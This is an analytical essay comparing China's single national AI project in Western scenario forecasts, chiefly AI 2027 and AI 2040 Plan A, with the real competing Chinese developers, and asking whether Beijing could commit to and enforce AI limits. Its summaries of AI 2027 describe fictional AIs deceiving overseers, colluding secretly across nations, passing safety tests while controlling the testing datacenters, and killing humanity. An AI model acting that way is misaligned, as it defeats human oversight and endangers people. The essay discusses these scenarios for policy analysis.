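# China's AI effort in Western AGI scenarios and in reality: the single national project compared with the actual industry

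## Scenario forecasts, China's AI developers and the question to be judged

A scenario forecast is a story, with dates, of how artificial intelligence might develop, written to make its predictions concrete enough to check. In several Western scenario forecasts, China has a national project, meaning a single state-directed AI effort that has absorbed the country's main developers, researchers and chips. In December 2026, however, China's leading models come from competing companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The Party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) has money in some of these companies and oversees all of them. This difference matters most in scenarios that depend on a deal between Washington and Beijing, because Beijing would have to be able to promise limits on AI credibly and make Chinese developers keep to them.

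### Who writes scenarios, and who reads them

The best-known scenario forecast is AI 2027, published in April 2025. In its story, an American company automates AI research, and China gathers its new chips at one site and steals the company's model. The story then splits into two endings, a race and a slowdown. AI 2027 predicts that the contest will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender".

Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that forecasting had been part of his job at OpenAI, and that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He also personally guessed that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028. In the story this happens in 2027.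 Specific dates like these allow readers to check a scenario against events.

Readers scrutinize a scenario's dates more than its background assumptions. A story about a race needs a Chinese competitor, and one competitor is much easier to write than a dozen. A reader can therefore argue at length over the year in which coding becomes automated without noticing that they have accepted a merger of the whole Chinese industry.

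US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's scenario. When asked whether the United States might pause AI development, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Official concern about AI has since become easier to find. International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) covered a report in which the House intelligence committee warned that a failure of imagination about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster like the attacks of September 11, 2001. Scenarios are an obvious remedy for such a failure. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, described a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents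 served in the Defense Department at the time or had done so before. This evidence does not prove that officials get their picture of China from scenarios, but Vance's answer shows that an assumption about China can directly shape what an American official thinks is possible.

### Four basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a capable person. Researchers have no agreed test for it. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, which today comes mostly from specialised chips in datacenters. A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains models about as capable as the best available.

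Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes them from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Once others have downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor its government can recall them, so any limit on such a model has to take effect before release.

### The Chinese developers

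Lambert's examples of open-weight model families include four from China: Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. The list of important Chinese developers is longer and includes large internet platforms, start-ups and state institutes.

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models.
- Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- ByteDance, the company behind the video app Douyin, runs the Doubao chatbot.
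- Baidu, the search company, brought out Ernie Bot a few months after ChatGPT.
- Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, designs the Ascend AI chips and trains models of its own.
- DeepSeek, a start-up connected to the hedge fund High-Flyer, released the R1 model in January 2025.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- Zhipu, a Beijing start-up that also trades as Z.ai, makes the GLM models.
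- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, makes language and video models.
- StepFun, also a Shanghai start-up, makes the Step models.
- The Beijing Academy of AI is a research institute with backing from the city and the science ministry.
- Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed laboratory, makes the Intern models.

At least two of the start-ups are aiming for AGI. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, restated the company's commitment to that goal in a July memo to employees, and *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, attributes the same goal to DeepSeek. Rhodium describes a government strategy that instead emphasizes using cheap, nearly leading models across industry, partly because American chip controls limit China's total compute.

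### Where Chinese models stand in December 2026

The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the US frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as well. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and the open-weight lag grows by a day each day until a stronger open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

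Raschka's count leaves out models that American companies keep private, which may have reached these scores earlier, and Chinese models without open weights.

The estimated gap depends heavily on the test used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's analysis of the earlier Kimi K3, put the model 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3. The Epoch index estimates how hard each benchmark is and infers one general capability score from all the results. Kimi K3 did badly on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where it trailed a seven-month-old American model. The Epoch index is the better guide to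 general capability, while the Artificial Analysis index is closer to measuring everyday usefulness.

Both figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A race scenario depends on how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which has to be forecast. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01's central estimate was that Moonshot would take about eight and a half months to match it, until late December. Moonshot may have been a little quicker, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's scale by early November, and scaling01 rated Fable 5 almost level with Mythos Preview. This is weak evidence because the two scales differ.

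The lag has been wider over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, which maintains the capabilities index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Newspapers often report the difference in scores instead. Caixin Global (2026) cited a difference of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave around 3%. A small difference in score can still mean a lag of several months, particularly on tests where the best models are already near the top. China Daily's observation that a wider group of Chinese developers now matches DeepSeek's advances is more useful for judging a scenario, because it means the country's progress no longer depends on one company.

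The gap is much larger in some skills. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro has since replaced Kimi K3.

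The three-month figure may not last. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for large amounts of advanced American compute that Chinese companies use in overseas datacenters. OpenAI and Anthropic have also become better at blocking distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes the effects, citing people familiar with the companies. Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, which could now slip into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. The sources are anonymous, and the companies have some interest in making the controls look either harsh or futile, but outsiders can check whether a release date was missed.

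AI 2027 also puts China a few months behind when its story branches, so it is close to the real industry on capability. Its account of who holds the Chinese models matches the industry less closely.

### The state bodies

"Beijing" is shorthand for several bodies with different powers, all under the Party leadership. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the plans that ministries and provinces carry out. These include the 2017 national AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" policy, which aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027.

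The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, tends to consider how much a rule would slow growth. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the filing regime, under which companies must submit public-facing generative AI services for review and registration before launch. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted 238 such filings in 2024, up from 64 the year before. The two bodies have competed for influence over AI. The Cyberspace Administration dominated from 2020 to 2022, and the planners gained influence after Chinese leaders saw from ChatGPT that their companies were behind.

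The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards for electronics, telecoms and software. State asset offices, one national and many local, hold the government's shares in state-owned enterprises and supervise how those enterprises are run. They matter for AI where a state-owned enterprise or a government fund has bought a stake in a developer.

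A foreign government seeking a limit on AI training would thus deal with a leadership that can sign an agreement, a regulator that knows the companies, and a planning agency that has reasons to object.

### Commitment and enforcement

Commitment is a government's ability to make promises that the other side has reason to believe. Enforcement is its ability to make companies and officials inside its borders obey a limit. People often treat the two as the same when they talk about China, reasoning that such a powerful state could carry out whatever it agreed to.

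Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that nobody will train a model above a certain size for one year. Beijing orders its companies to stop, and all of them do. But Washington has seen only an announcement. It cannot tell whether a state laboratory is still secretly training such a model, or whether Beijing will withdraw the order in three months. If Washington keeps training because of these doubts, the agreement collapses even though every Chinese company obeyed.

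Conversely, Beijing might intend to keep its promise and admit inspectors, while a start-up continues its work on chips it rents in a third country. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, would help with both problems, but it cannot bind a government that later changes its mind.

China's recent history offers evidence on each ability. According to the Carnegie Endowment, between 2020 and 2022 the authorities halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it had listed in New York. Few governments could have done as much so quickly. But these were large companies whose conduct was public, whereas a training run takes place inside a datacenter, where it is harder to observe. From late 2022 the same authorities relaxed their controls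 because the economy was weak and Chinese AI had fallen behind. A government with enough discretion to stop its companies quickly can let them resume just as quickly, which is a reason to rate its enforcement highly and its commitment lower.

### The order of the checks

A scenario's picture of China is easiest to judge in six steps, taken in order because each answer limits how the next one can be interpreted.

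1. Write down what the scenario assumes. Record which companies merge, when, on whose orders and with what share of the country's chips.
2. Find out who owns the developers. State money can enter through several layers of funds, so this means tracing shareholders back to their final owners.
3. Find out who controls them. The Party-state can direct a company in which it holds no shares, and it can hold shares without running the company.
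4. Locate the chips. A merger on paper changes little if the compute stays scattered among rival clouds or sits in datacenters abroad.
5. Ask whether the structure could change. A forecast about 2028 is not wrong because the industry was divided in 2026, so the pressures for and against consolidation (the process of bringing separate companies' staff, chips and models under one project) need weighing.
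6. Put the corrected picture back into the scenario and see whether its agreement still works. Beijing's record with past bans bears on enforcement here, and the other side's reasons for trusting Beijing bear on commitment.

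## What AI 2027 assumes about China, date by date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells its story month by month, mostly from the American side. China appears in a few paragraphs at a time, usually when it threatens the lead of OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional name for the top American company. The scenario covers the merger of China's whole AI industry in one paragraph and some notes.

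A reader can extract the assumptions by going through AI 2027 in date order and listing each sentence in which someone in China does something or owns some amount of something. Each entry records the month, whether the sentence is in the main text or a note, and whether AI 2027 gives a reason for it. The reader then asks what else would have to be true. For example, "The companies merge" also assumes that someone can order them to, and that founders, investors and staff go along.

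This section separates AI 2027's main text from its notes because the notes are often more cautious and some contradict the main text.

### From several companies to one

In late 2025, OpenBrain wants to beat both its American rivals and China, whose leading company *AI 2027* calls DeepCent. In a note, *AI 2027* describes DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others as having strong AGI projects, and explains that it uses a fictional company to avoid singling one out. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, describes OpenBrain and DeepCent as pseudonyms for whichever companies lead.

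AI 2027 starts with an industry that has several strong developers, much like the real one, and the two countries differ only later. OpenBrain's American rivals continue to act independently, and in July 2027 they lobby for regulations that would slow OpenBrain down. DeepCent's Chinese rivals appear only as companies about to become part of DeepCent's project.

AI 2027 introduces nearly all of the structure of China's AI effort in mid-2026. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, from smuggled Taiwanese chips, older imported chips and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary has long preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race. He then "sets in motion the nationalization of Chinese AI research".

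The companies first have to share information with each other. Over the following year, all the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent, where they pool their algorithms, data and compute. The state also creates the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The zone contains a huge new datacenter for DeepCent, along with secure housing and offices to which the researchers will eventually move.

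A note in AI 2027 describes the Chinese companies combining their work gradually. At first they exchange only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own projects. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and dividing up jobs, so that one company's datacenter might train a new model while another's produces synthetic data for it. The scenario's date for that stage has now arrived, but the real companies are still releasing rival models.

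In AI 2027, almost half of China's AI compute soon works for the collective, and over 80% of new chips go to the CDZ. AI 2027 explains in another note why these shares are not higher. Much of the existing compute runs recommendation algorithms for websites and social networks, or sits in small, scattered clusters. Many companies had already secured large orders of new chips for other purposes, and they "don't want to contribute 100% of their compute" to the national effort.

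That note is the only place in the story where Chinese companies and the state want different things. The disagreement is over by the end of the year, when the CDZ's share of new chips reaches 90% or more. AI 2027 does not say whether the companies were paid, threatened or persuaded. This is probably its most important gap for a reader who wants to know whether Beijing can make developers obey a limit.

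### A stolen model and a protected site

In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. An appendix describes how the thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the model in fragments from 25 servers in under two hours. DeepCent receives the weights and starts using them to speed up its research. Because of the earlier merger, Beijing doesn't have to choose which company gets the stolen model or give it to several rivals at once.

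The US President responds by authorizing cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little damage because the CDZ has cut its outside connections and separated its internal networks. The merger therefore gives China a site it can defend, as well as a larger pool of chips. But AI 2027 points out in a note to one of its endings that a single site is also a single point of failure, so DeepCent has to work more cautiously. AI 2027 estimates that American attacks, and the precautions against them, slow the company by about 25% in December 2027 and 40% in February 2028.

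AI 2027 also discusses the engineering problems of pooling chips from different makers. The Chinese chips are weaker on average, they do not always connect well, and many cannot run the Nvidia software that American developers use. In the scenario, DeepCent solves most of these problems within about a month, with help from the stolen Agent-2. This is a fair treatment of a real technical difficulty, but the scenario has no comparable discussion of how rival managers and research teams would work together.

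By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and moving at half its pace. China has far less compute than the United States, and AI 2027 says its "only advantage is centralization". American officials ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacenters. Hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips come from.

### The compute figures

AI 2027 gives the size of China's effort at three dates. The totals marked "implied" are the size of the CDZ divided by its share of national compute.

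| Date in the story | China's AI compute | In the CDZ | Working for DeepCent's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 12% of the world total; 3 million H100-equivalents | Power supply ready, most chips still to come | Almost 50% |
| February 2027 | About 5 million H100-equivalents (implied) | 40%; 2 million H100-equivalents; 2 gigawatts | No figure |
| August 2027 | 10% of the world total; about 8.3 million H100-equivalents (implied) | 60%; 5 million H100-equivalents; 4 gigawatts | "Almost all" in the main text, 75% in a note |

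The figures for the CDZ are reasonably consistent. Between mid-2026 and February 2027 China gains about 2 million H100-equivalents, and sending 80% to 90% of them to the CDZ would fill most of the site. The implied total for August 2027 is also close to a tenth of the 80 million H100-equivalents that *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects for the whole world in late 2027.

AI 2027's main text describes a more complete merger than its notes do. In the main text, almost all of China's compute is working for DeepCent in August 2027, but the note to that passage gives 60% in the CDZ and another 15% that DeepCent uses elsewhere for less important work. That leaves a quarter of the country's AI compute outside the project a year after the merger began. The notes are also inconsistent about the CDZ's share of new chips in late 2026, which is 90% or more in one note and 80% in a later one.

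The 10% figure is more confusing because it refers to several different things. The short summary of AI 2027 gives the CDZ alone 10% of the world's compute in 2026. In the full text, 10% is the share of China as a whole in August 2027, but a few paragraphs earlier it is DeepCent's share. *Why America Wins*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project, gives China 15% of the world's compute and has the national project gather 10 of those 15 percentage points.

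On the full text's numbers, the CDZ would have about 6% of the world's compute in August 2027. The summary's figure is 10%, nearly twice as high, and for an earlier date. The share of China's compute outside the project is a quarter in the full text and a third in the follow-up post. An agreement would have to cover those chips too, so anyone quoting the 10% figure should specify which total it refers to.

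The supplement makes it hard to see how much the merger changes. In the list of who uses the world's compute, Dean gives separate lines to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI but only one to China, "China AI development", even for 2024, when no merger had happened in the story or in reality. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed among the owners of compute, but as a single group. The follow-up post gives a figure for one individual company, DeepSeek, which has barely 1% of the world total. If an administrative decision made DeepSeek the leader of a project with 10%, its compute would grow about tenfold relative to everyone else's.

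### Offers and refusals

China wants an agreement for most of the story. In August 2027 it fears it is losing and approaches American diplomats about arms control, but its overtures "lead nowhere". American officials have considered what a treaty might look like but prefer to increase their own lead. In October the New York Times reports that OpenBrain's new model, Agent-4, may be misaligned, meaning it may have goals its developers did not intend. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China, India, Israel and Russia join them.

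Which ending follows depends on whether a committee of OpenBrain executives and American officials votes to go on using Agent-4.

In the **race ending**, the committee votes to continue. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary fears that a much stronger American AI could help the United States overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause AI development.

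AI 2027 does not describe the concessions. Most of the American public supports negotiations, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. Nobody in the American government asks whether Beijing would keep its promise or could make its developers comply. The offer fails because the leading side does not want a deal, so the episode does not test whether China could deliver one.

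The two countries reach an agreement in 2029, after a large arms buildup. They replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish. But the American and Chinese AIs have designed it to serve their own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain gives up its lead to build a model that humans can monitor. By December 2027 the two sides have models of similar ability, but the American project has five times as much compute. China wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if that doesn't happen. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspection body, and the two governments have already worked on the technology for checking compliance.

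The talks still fail. AI 2027 calls the main problem political, because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in. The two governments also aren't convinced that the technology can guarantee each other's honesty.

An appendix describes four ways to verify an agreement:

- Intelligence agencies could look for large training runs, although a well-hidden one might escape them.
- Both countries could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors check. This is the most reliable method, and it is extremely expensive.
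- Each country could register its chips with the other and fit them with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are doing. The two sides would design the devices together and supervise the installation.
- AI might eventually make lie detectors good enough to ask officials directly whether they are cheating.

AI 2027 predicts that both governments will keep some secret datacenters. It considers this tolerable under the third method, because AI research needs a lot of compute and a small hidden site could not keep up with the large monitored ones.

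In all four methods, the possible cheat is a government. The appendix does not consider a company that hides a training run from its own government, or a local official who helps it. In the story, the merger makes a promise from Beijing almost the same as compliance by Chinese developers, because DeepCent then holds most of the chips and researchers. AI 2027 never states this assumption, but it belongs on the list with the others.

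Events in early 2028 depend on the same assumption. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned, and the Party orders the company to adopt a safety method that will not slow it down much. DeepCent complies, but the method turns out to be a bad choice. In February OpenBrain's AI lists a deal with China among several options, but the President decides to try to win outright.

In June 2028, American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2, the latest Chinese model, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then suggest tests that China could run in its own datacenters. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. When the Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those datacenters, the talks make no further progress.

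This refusal is more informative than the earlier ones. Full access to the weights would have let China prove its model safe, or discover that it was not, but it would also have given a rival the country's most valuable secret. Merging the industry does not make that choice easier and may make it harder, because all of China's best work is now in one model.

The AIs settle the matter themselves in July 2028. DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4, the American superintelligence, that it does not care about China and will sell it out for a share of the resources in space. Together they write a treaty that both publics can accept, and the same mechanism enforces the public treaty and the secret bargain:

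1. The two AIs design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the treaty, whatever anyone later orders it to do.
2. They design chips that can run only this AI, and factories start producing them.
3. Both countries replace their old chips at the same rate, under international monitoring and with the most important ones first, so that neither gains by backing out halfway.

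AI 2027 explains in another appendix why this works without trust. If one side breaks the agreement when 30% of the chips are in place, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that upholds the treaty, as well as everything the other country has. Hidden datacenters also become dangerous to keep, because the country's own systems will search for them.

The treaty thus solves the problem of commitment by taking the decision away from governments. But first, each government has to get most of the AI chips in its country replaced. In AI 2027, one project already owns most of China's chips, and the job would be different with a dozen owners. After the treaty, around 2030, the Party's AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and it loses power in a bloodless coup. A real Chinese leader who foresaw this would have a strong reason not to sign.

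### What the authors argue for and what they posit

Kokotajlo and colleagues support several parts of this account. They estimate that in the year to mid-2026 China adds 450,000 H100-equivalents from smuggling, 800,000 from Huawei and 250,000 from legal imports, which doubles its stock from 1.5 to 3 million. They explain how the theft could happen and how verification might work. They also argue that China would want to pool its chips because a country with so little compute could hardly keep up if it stayed divided.

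A motive for merging does not show that a merger would happen, though, and three other parts of the account come with no argument.

In AI 2027, the merger of China's AI companies begins in mid-2026, the companies are sharing model weights by the end of that year, and the best researchers are all in one collective by about mid-2027. AI 2027 cites no earlier Chinese merger that went this fast. According to an appendix, the forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and the merger begins inside that period. But the forecast is grounded in trends in compute, algorithms and test scores, and no such trend exists for a decision by the General Secretary.

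The same caution applies to adjusting the dates. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts measurable progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so it would be reasonable to move the technical milestones back accordingly. The merger could also come later if Chinese leaders are waiting for stronger AI to alarm them, but it could come early or never.

AI 2027 gives less detail about how China makes its companies consolidate than about how the United States does so in the slowdown ending. In that ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain in November 2027. Most of their compute goes to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%.

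In AI 2027, the companies agree because their leaders get places in the merged project and seats on the committee that oversees it. In return, they accept token payments and do not sue. According to an earlier note, their resistance would create "a huge political and legal nightmare". AI 2027 also notes that another 20% of the world's compute is in the United States but is too scattered or too heavily used to include.

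AI 2027 mentions no law, payment, bargain or committee seats that bring about the Chinese merger. It may assume that a one-party state does not need them. Beijing's halting of Ant Group's share sale and its fine on Alibaba give that view some support, but both were much simpler than getting rival research teams to give up their best work and produce something better together.

AI 2027 gives China a single decision-maker, and the country's AI push starts only when the General Secretary changes his mind. Hawks and doves in the Party argue about Taiwan and about stealing more weights, but no regulator, planning agency, province or company founder objects to the merger of China's AI companies. In Washington, by contrast, a staffer gives the President a memo on nationalizing OpenBrain in early 2027, and advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it because it would "kill the goose that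 lays the golden eggs". Chinese founders could make the same argument to their own government.

Some of this imbalance comes from telling the story from the American side. AI 2027 also says that its authors considered many other branches and are not particularly attached to this one, and it invites readers to write their own from wherever they think the story goes wrong.

AI 2027 also states that it is a forecast, not a recommendation, and that it does not endorse many of the choices in either ending. It would therefore be a mistake to cite it as advice to nationalize AI companies in either country. The Chinese merger can fairly be judged as a prediction, but AI 2027 is less explicit about its uncertainty there than elsewhere. When OpenBrain signs a particular kind of defence contract, for example, a note warns that the authors are not at all confident about the type of contract and chose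 one to be concrete. The nationalization of China's AI industry has no such warning.

In a follow-up post to AI 2027, the AI Futures Project lists quick and almost complete centralization in China among its "conservative assumptions". The assumption is conservative about which country will lead, the subject of the post, because the United States stays ahead even if China merges nearly everything and the United States hardly merges at all. If the Chinese merger fails, the American lead grows. But the same assumption is optimistic about whether an agreement would hold, because it means that Beijing never has to make a second company comply.

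## How other scenarios picture China's AI effort

AI 2027 merges China's AI industry, but in the AI Futures Project's next large scenario, AI 2040: Plan A (published in July 2026), Alibaba and DeepSeek are still separate companies in the 2030s, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing has to cover each of them. Some other writers treat the Chinese Communist Party as the rival and hardly mention companies. In one short scenario, by contrast, Chinese companies sway the regulators who are supposed to control them.

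### The Party as the rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series Situational Awareness in June 2024, seven months before DeepSeek released R1. He expected the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in an effort he called "the Project". Its rival in his account is the Chinese Communist Party, which would steal American algorithms and model weights and might build power plants and chip factories faster than the United States could. Chinese developers have almost no independent role, and Aschenbrenner does not explain how the Party would come to direct them. He would answer that the industry of 2024 was a poor guide, because he expected an extraordinary effort from Beijing once its leaders understood what AGI meant.

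In Situational Awareness, the United States offers China an agreement once the American lead is decisive. Washington promises not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China accepts limits on the technology's spread. Aschenbrenner reasons that Beijing will sign because it will know it cannot win. This reasoning leaves open how Beijing would make its developers comply.

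Governments have little reason to merge their AI companies in a scenario where AI is not a decisive technology. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five futures. In one, called Plateau, AI runs into technical limits. American investment stalls, Europe builds on open-source models, and by 2027 the interesting work has moved to small, cheap models that run locally. Plateau has models still fumbling basic reasoning in 2026, which did not happen. It still contrasts usefully with AI 2027, where the General Secretary acts only because he comes to believe that he is losing a race that matters.

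### Plan A keeps the companies separate

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announces the Plan A scenario, describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction, but China's behaviour in it is closer to a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander, who contributed to both Plan A and AI 2027, explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to. Readers can therefore judge Plan A's portrayal of China by the same standard as AI 2027's.

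In Plan A, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the winner chooses among five policies:

- Plan D is to race at full speed.
- Plan C is to slow down slightly for safety, while keeping a lead over China.
- Plan B is to slow down and also hold China back, by means that range from strict export controls to sabotage and military strikes.
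- Plan S is to shut down frontier development everywhere.
- Plan A is a deal with China under which both countries slow down, check on each other, and reach superintelligence in 2040.

Plan A calls for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to scale up slowly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo gave a political reason for this to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He said that even several frontier companies are "a monopoly waiting to happen" if they are all in one country, because its government could nationalize them. Plan A therefore treats centralization as a danger wherever it happens, while AI 2027 counted it as China's only advantage.

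A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement doubted that private ownership could survive such a deal. The reader argued that a government would have no reason to make the deal unless it believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to need a treaty, and that a government that believed this would be unlikely to leave the technology with private companies. The comment was about Washington, which could use the Defense Production Act, but the argument is at least as strong for Beijing, which faces fewer legal obstacles. A deal meant to keep the companies apart might therefore give both governments a reason to take them over.

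### How the deal would reach a Chinese company

Plan A controls AI companies mainly through their chips. After both countries have declared their compute, all new training stops while they negotiate, as *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains. Astral Codex Ten describes the rest of the process:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design them, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few manufacturers make them, including TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China. The governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check that they do.
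2. The two sides establish where all the existing chips are. Most are in datacenters too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that they could trace 98.5%.
3. The chips move to licensed datacenters, or "whitesites", which the other country's auditors may enter. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.
4. In the early 2030s companies start training stronger models again, under a limit on capability that both countries raise at the same rate and at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts.

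A company such as Alibaba would keep its staff, customers and commercial products. It would need a licence to buy chips, could train models only where American auditors could watch, and would publish its architectures and training methods. Under the proposal in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the operator of any datacenter that trains AI would have to enter basic information, such as the size of training runs, in a public database. It would also have to be possible to prove that the datacenter runs the code it is supposed to run. Datacenters that only serve customers would keep their users' data private, and limits on the bandwidth between chips would make them very inefficient for training.

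The deal would also require many Chinese developers, including the makers of Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, to stop publishing the weights of their best models. They would gain access to the methods of Anthropic and OpenAI. Plan A advises against publishing the weights of frontier models because a secret project could build on them and anyone can remove their safeguards. This condition may be negotiable. In a reply to the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a Plan A co-author wrote that the plan would still work without the ban on open weights.

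Another condition is that each country would put its newest chips in new datacenters that its rival could easily seize, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Each side could also hold switches that disable the other's new chips. If the agreement collapsed, both countries would lose the compute they had added under it, so neither could use it to race. This arrangement, called mutually assured compute destruction, is meant to substitute for trust. Beijing would not need to believe an American promise if it could destroy the compute the Americans would need to break it.

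The arrangement would put a Chinese company's best hardware on foreign soil, where Beijing has much less physical control. Some readers doubted that Canadian voters would ever allow it. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo responded by suggesting picking another country that wants the money and influence.

### Who polices the companies

In Plan A, each government regulates its own companies, and every participating country can check what the others are doing. There is no global regulator. Chinese officials would police Chinese companies, with foreign auditors on site. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the auditors might come from Singapore and Switzerland as well as from the United States and China.

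He does not think auditors are enough. A company inspected once a month can do as it likes between visits, and even a permanent inspector may mistake dangerous research for harmless safety work. Regulators are few, may lack expertise, and can be bribed or captured. Plan A therefore has companies publish logs from training datacenters in real time, so that rival companies and foreign governments can spot problems quickly.

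Plan A includes an example of how this would work, which *Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after release. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice at once. The technique could be very valuable, but safety tests are done before release and would be of little use if the model changed afterwards. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute goes up to the American President, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The two countries' regulators work out the details.

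This passage addresses enforcement more directly than anything in AI 2027. The company acts first, its regulators defend it, and the top leader has to overrule them. Plan A then assumes that the company obeys. That is fairly safe to assume as long as the company's chips are in monitored datacenters, because everyone would see if the research continued.

The essay objects to an earlier step. Plan A explains in detail how national regulators bind companies, but it has no procedure for settling a dispute between the two governments, short of destroying each other's compute. The essay compares the result to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and adds that China might want to trigger the destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to propose, would gladly adopt a better one, and considered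 even a loose arrangement much safer than no deal. That may be true, but it does not resolve the essay's main worry that neither government would sign something so loose.

### Missing chips and captured regulators

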